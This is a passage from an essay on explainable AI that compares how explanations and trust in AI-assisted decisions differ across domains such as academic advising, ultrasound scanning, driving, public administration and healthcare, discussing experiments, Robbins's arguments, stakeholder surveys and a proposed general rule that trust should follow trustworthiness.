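To compare how people react to what they see an expert do, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of an ultrasound scan for blood clots in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one version, the technician checked the scan against a reference book. In another, he asked an AI system to check it. In the third, the AI monitored the scan automatically. The technician made either no mistakes or two, which he always corrected, so every scan ended well. The AI was always right. Kim and colleagues then combined the results with those of their earlier experiment, in which 157 people dealt with an academic adviser under similar conditions.

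Mistakes lowered people's opinion of the expert in both domains. Averaged across the two, trust was 68 out of 100 after mistakes and 79 without them, and all seven other ratings of the expert also fell. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the domains in the size of these drops, but the samples were too small to show that the drops were equal.

How AI was used in the work had a different effect in each domain on at least one rating, the expert's competence. The figures below show how people rated it on a seven-point scale.

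| | No AI | Expert asks the AI | AI monitors automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic advising | 5.87 | 5.67 | 5.73 |
| Ultrasound scan | 4.61 | 4.99 | 5.71 |

In medicine, people considered the technician clearly more competent when the AI monitored him automatically than in either of the other versions. In advising, the differences between versions could easily be due to chance. Competence was the only one of the eight ratings for which the difference between domains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiments also differed in format as well as subject, since participants used an interactive program in the advising experiment and watched a video in the medical one.

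Neither experiment varied explanations, so they cannot show whether an explanation that builds trust in an adviser would also build trust in a technician. They do show that one reaction can carry over to a new domain while another does not. People had good reason to think less of a technician's skill because of his mistakes, but no reason to think more of it because of automatic monitoring. They rated the technician without AI as the least competent of the three, even though he had to find and correct his mistakes himself, which takes more skill.

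## Why does no single rule hold across domains?

An academic adviser and an ultrasound technician differ in many ways, so an experiment that compares people's reactions to them cannot show which difference matters. Comparisons between driving, public administration and healthcare have the same problem. At least six features vary between these domains, and each one changes how useful an explanation is.

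### Six features of a decision

No single rule holds across domains partly because the people who have to trust a system, such as radiologists, patients and regulators, need different explanations. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argue that people disagree about what "explainable" means because they belong to groups with different concerns. One person's needs can also change. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk program when she starts using it, but the reasons for a particular estimate when treating a patient.

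An explanation can also come too late. Suppose a program is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases and its explanations reveal 3 of those errors. Users can prevent all 3 if they always have time to react, but only 0.3 on average if they have time in one case in ten, even with the same explanations. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) warns that too much detail in an explanation could itself delay an operator's decision at a critical moment.

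If errors soon become obvious, as crashes usually do, people can count them and adjust their trust. But a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years. When errors stay hidden, a clean record is weak evidence of reliability, and an explanation may be the only early sign of a fault, as it was with the pneumonia model's rule about asthma.

Some questions have a right answer regardless of the reasons anyone gives. For example, a biopsy can settle whether a mole is cancerous. But whether someone is the best candidate for a job depends partly on which qualities ought to count, so there is no independent standard to measure a hiring program's record against, and the program's reasons are part of what makes its choice good or bad.

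People may also be entitled to reasons for a decision even when giving them doesn't improve any decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* challenges this idea, arguing that people want explanations for purposes that automated systems can barely serve, if at all, and recommending that such systems be judged by their outcomes. But good outcomes overall would not help a woman find out that an authority refused her a benefit because it had someone else's payslips.

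Finally, whoever answers for harm needs enough information to defend a decision or refuse to make it. The University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024) reports Melissa McCradden and Ian Stedman's argument that a good clinical decision must be legally defensible as well as good for the patient. Even so, they consider it problematic at present to require an explanation of every prediction, and note that doctors have to weigh many other factors even when a tool is very accurate. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) suggests that it is sometimes good that nobody is fully responsible, because some choices are tragic whatever people do. That may relieve whoever would have had to choose, but it leaves anyone harmed with nobody to complain to.

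The typical answers for the three domains are as follows.

| | Driving | Public administration | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to trust the system? | Passengers and supervising drivers | People subject to its decisions, who may never use it | Clinicians, and patients through them |
| Can they act on an explanation in time? | Seldom in an emergency | Usually, by appealing | Usually, before treatment starts |
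| Do errors become visible? | Crashes do, at once | Often only after complaints or an audit | Some do, but it can take years |
| Is there a right answer apart from the reasons? | Mostly | On questions of fact, but less so where officials have discretion | For a diagnosis, but less so for a treatment |
| Is the affected person entitled to reasons? | Seldom during a ride | Usually | Enough to give informed consent |
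| Who answers for harm? | The driver or the company | The authority | The clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer |

Many of these answers need a "but" or an "or", because decisions differ within each domain too.

### Different decisions in the same sector

A passenger in a robotaxi cannot drive it, while an investigator can study the same car's data for months after a crash. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes an engineering standard, IEEE P7001, that rates transparency separately for five groups, including end users and accident investigators. For end users, the scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5, for continuous explanations that adapt. A system reaches level 3 if it can answer "why?" about a specific case and level 4 if it can answer "what if?". A car that recorded everything but explained nothing to its passengers could therefore serve investigators well and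 still get 0 for end users.

Parking fines and fraud accusations both belong to public administration, and in both cases the authority should give its reasons. For a parking fine, a photograph with the time, the place and the rule is usually enough. The driver can compare it with what she remembers, and she does not need to know how the software read her number plate. An accusation of fraud is about what someone knew and intended, which a photograph cannot show. The accused person needs to know which of her statements the authority doubts and why, and auditors need to know why a model flagged her. Being investigated can also harm her even if the authority later clears her.

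In healthcare, a scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, and later tests can reveal mistakes. The best treatment also depends on what the patient wants, as it did for the singer with throat cancer.

Even a single disease or program can call for different explanations. Buijsman describes a sepsis program by Zhang and colleagues that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, whereas other programs estimate the risk of sepsis. The doctor can then use the test results to explain her diagnosis without mentioning the program. He also describes a health insurer whose program automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to an employee, who judges them without AI advice and pays many of them. People whose claims are paid have nothing to contest, and the employee can explain each rejection.

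Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the program that contributed to it. This works well for individual rejections, but it could hide unequal treatment. In the example of the benefit checks, the program might send valid claims from one group to employees more often and so delay payment of those claims.

These examples suggest that "domain" mostly stands in for the six features. If so, decisions with similar features should need similar explanations even in different sectors, and some do. A parking fine resembles a scan, because both raise a question of fact that someone can check against an image. A fraud accusation is more like a crash inquiry, because both require people to reconstruct what happened and decide who was at fault.

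The sector still matters. It gives a useful first guess about whether people have a right to reasons, since most public decisions create that right and most car journeys do not. Sectors also have their own institutions, such as clinical trials, appeal tribunals and crash investigators, which determine what evidence exists and who can use it.

But no one has properly tested whether the features explain the differences. The citizens' juries and Danish surveys compared whole sectors, which differ in many features at once. A better experiment would vary one feature at a time within a sector, for example by telling some patients that a mistake would come to light within a day and others that it would take five years. Without such experiments, it is too easy to explain any difference between sectors by adding another feature to the list.

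### Robbins on decisions and algorithms

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she suddenly starts to dance and cannot say why. It would be absurd to conclude that children in general must be explicable, and he thinks the many principles that require explicable AI make the same mistake. He thinks a decision requires an explanation if it could cause harm, which includes violating someone's rights.

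One of his examples of a harmless decision is a bank's program blocking a card after a suspicious payment. The customer can say whether she made the payment, so the bank only needs to know how well the program performs. Another is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it was 93% accurate and about 30 seconds faster than human operators, who were 73% accurate.

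When a decision does require an explanation, as with a loan, Robbins argues that the loan officer can use it only if she already knows which reasons are acceptable. In that case, programmers could write those reasons into ordinary rules, and the bank would not need machine learning. He concludes that opaque machine learning should not make decisions that require explanations.

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, applies this view to post-hoc explanations and denies that they have any ethical value. If people can verify an output, as a biopsy verifies a diagnosis of skin cancer, they don't need the explanation. If they can't verify it, as with the choice of the best job candidate, they have to judge the considerations behind it, but they can't tell whether the explanation reports those considerations correctly. He compares this to judging a translation without being able to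 read the original language. He goes further in *What machines shouldn't do*, arguing that people should not delegate evaluations to machines.

Robbins is right that a rule for all AI would cover far too much. His way of sorting decisions is less convincing, because people often do not verify outputs that they could, and what matters is whether someone will actually check in time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 moles are cancerous and a program flags 18 of them. Biopsies will expose its false alarms, but the two patients whose cancers it missed will probably go home without one. The emergency-call software has a similar weakness. Robbins says it cannot cause harm, because a cardiac arrest it misses would also have gone unnoticed without it, but he admits in a footnote that operators might stop suspecting a cardiac arrest when the software gives no alert.

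The catch is also easier to avoid than he suggests. Doctors recognised that the asthma rule was dangerous, although they could not have written a better model, because it is easier to spot one bad reason than to list all the good ones. People who know which facts should count may also not know how much weight to give each one. The 2HELPS2B seizure score shows that machine learning can find those weights for a model that anyone can read.

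Different people can also need different explanations of the same decision. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment-fraud system that handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which about 0.08% are fraudulent. It catches 83% of the frauds, and 71% of the transactions it flags are fraudulent. At those rates it would flag about 3,900 transactions a day, including about 1,100 legitimate ones. A customer may be satisfied once she has confirmed her payment, as Robbins expects. But regulators want to reconstruct why the system blocked it, and analysts want reasons that help them overrule mistakes quickly. The system has 200 milliseconds to produce both a score and an explanation, so it cannot prepare a long explanation for each of them.

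Robbins's claim that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value is too strong. He accepts that an imperfect explanation of how a program classifies moles could give researchers an idea about skin cancer to test. By the same reasoning, an imperfect explanation of a lending program could lead auditors to test whether it uses addresses as a substitute for race. The explanation would not prove or rule out discrimination, but it could start an investigation that protects people.

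### What builders and affected people say

Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who work on AI systems and seven people about whom others had made AI-assisted decisions. Both groups said that trust matters only when something is at risk. Some added that the task must be complex, since people who can easily judge an answer themselves don't need to trust it. One interviewee felt vulnerable even on the dating app Tinder, because its algorithm seemed to rate them as ugly. Vereschak and colleagues conclude that the field of use alone does not show how much risk people feel.

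Trust in a system depended more on the people around it than on its technical features. Interviewees mentioned the developers, other users, decision-makers and whoever had certified it.

Three of the practitioners thought explanations help people judge a recommendation, while another pointed out that people trust planes and cars without knowing how they work. The affected people who discussed explanations were mostly sceptical. One said that if people had time to study the explanations, "they would have made the decision themselves in the first place". Several of them wanted a chance to influence the decision, and one wished to "negotiate" with the system.

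This small study recruited people mainly through acquaintances and announcements. Five of the seven affected people had applied for jobs, and none described a medical decision or a car journey, so the interviews cannot show how domains differ. They also concern what leads people to trust a system, which may not justify that trust. One interviewee said people trust Tesla's products because they like Elon Musk, even when the products do not benefit them. Still, the interviews suggest that a right to reply may matter more to a rejected applicant than a better explanation.

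In a larger survey, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers about transparency, which they defined more broadly than explainability. All three groups mainly wanted transparency to ensure accuracy and privacy, but only 28% of users said that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Priorities also shifted with the situation. The gap probably exists partly because builders have more say in which kinds of transparency companies provide, so a single standard might suit its writers better than everyone else.

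### The case for a general rule

Despite these differences, one rule that might hold in every domain is that people should trust a system to the degree that it is trustworthy, and that explanations matter when they are evidence of trustworthiness or when someone is entitled to them.

One point in the rule's favour is that people should not trust an undeserving system in any domain. The rule is compatible with differences between domains in what counts as good evidence and who is entitled to reasons. Similarly, historians and chemists should both believe what the evidence supports, although historians look for it in archives and chemists in laboratories. The rule also gives the right result in very different cases, since it supports trust in the Swedish screening procedure but not in SAD PERSONS or Robodebt.

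Some of the rule's advice requires no knowledge of the domain. Extra trust should count as a success only if the system deserves it, and a readable model should be tested before it is accepted. People often ignore this advice, so the rule is still useful.

It leaves out some uses of explanations. A rejected borrower may find it helpful to know that paying off one debt would get her the loan, even if that fact is no evidence that the bank's program is good and she has no legal right to know it.

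The rule that trust should follow trustworthiness also cannot settle most practical choices without further details. Suppose a hospital wants to detect tumours in scans, and a benefits authority wants to decide whose claims to investigate for fraud. Each can choose between an opaque program that is right in 94% of cases and a readable one that is right in 91%. Both accept the rule, but neither can use it alone to decide which program to buy.

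The six features help the hospital choose. If it has followed up its patients, it knows which ones had tumours, so the 94% measures what patients care about. Doctors can order more tests before anyone has an operation, and few patients need to know how the program reads pixels. The hospital has good reason to choose the opaque program, as long as the program performs well in a trial with the hospital's own doctors.

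The authority's 94% is more doubtful. The authority knows who committed fraud only among the people it has already investigated, so the figure may partly reflect whom its officials suspected in the past. Some innocent people may have repaid money because they could not find their papers, and the records would list them as frauds. The people the authority accuses are also entitled to reasons. It should probably choose the readable program and investigate some claims at random to measure how accurate both programs are.

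*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes context as a key factor in which explanation is suitable, and notes that the EU's AI Act is built on the same idea. Because the Act lists specific high-risk uses, it can treat two uses in the same sector differently. Such a list is more useful to a hospital or an authority than a rule for all AI, and it is easier to apply than a new analysis of every decision.
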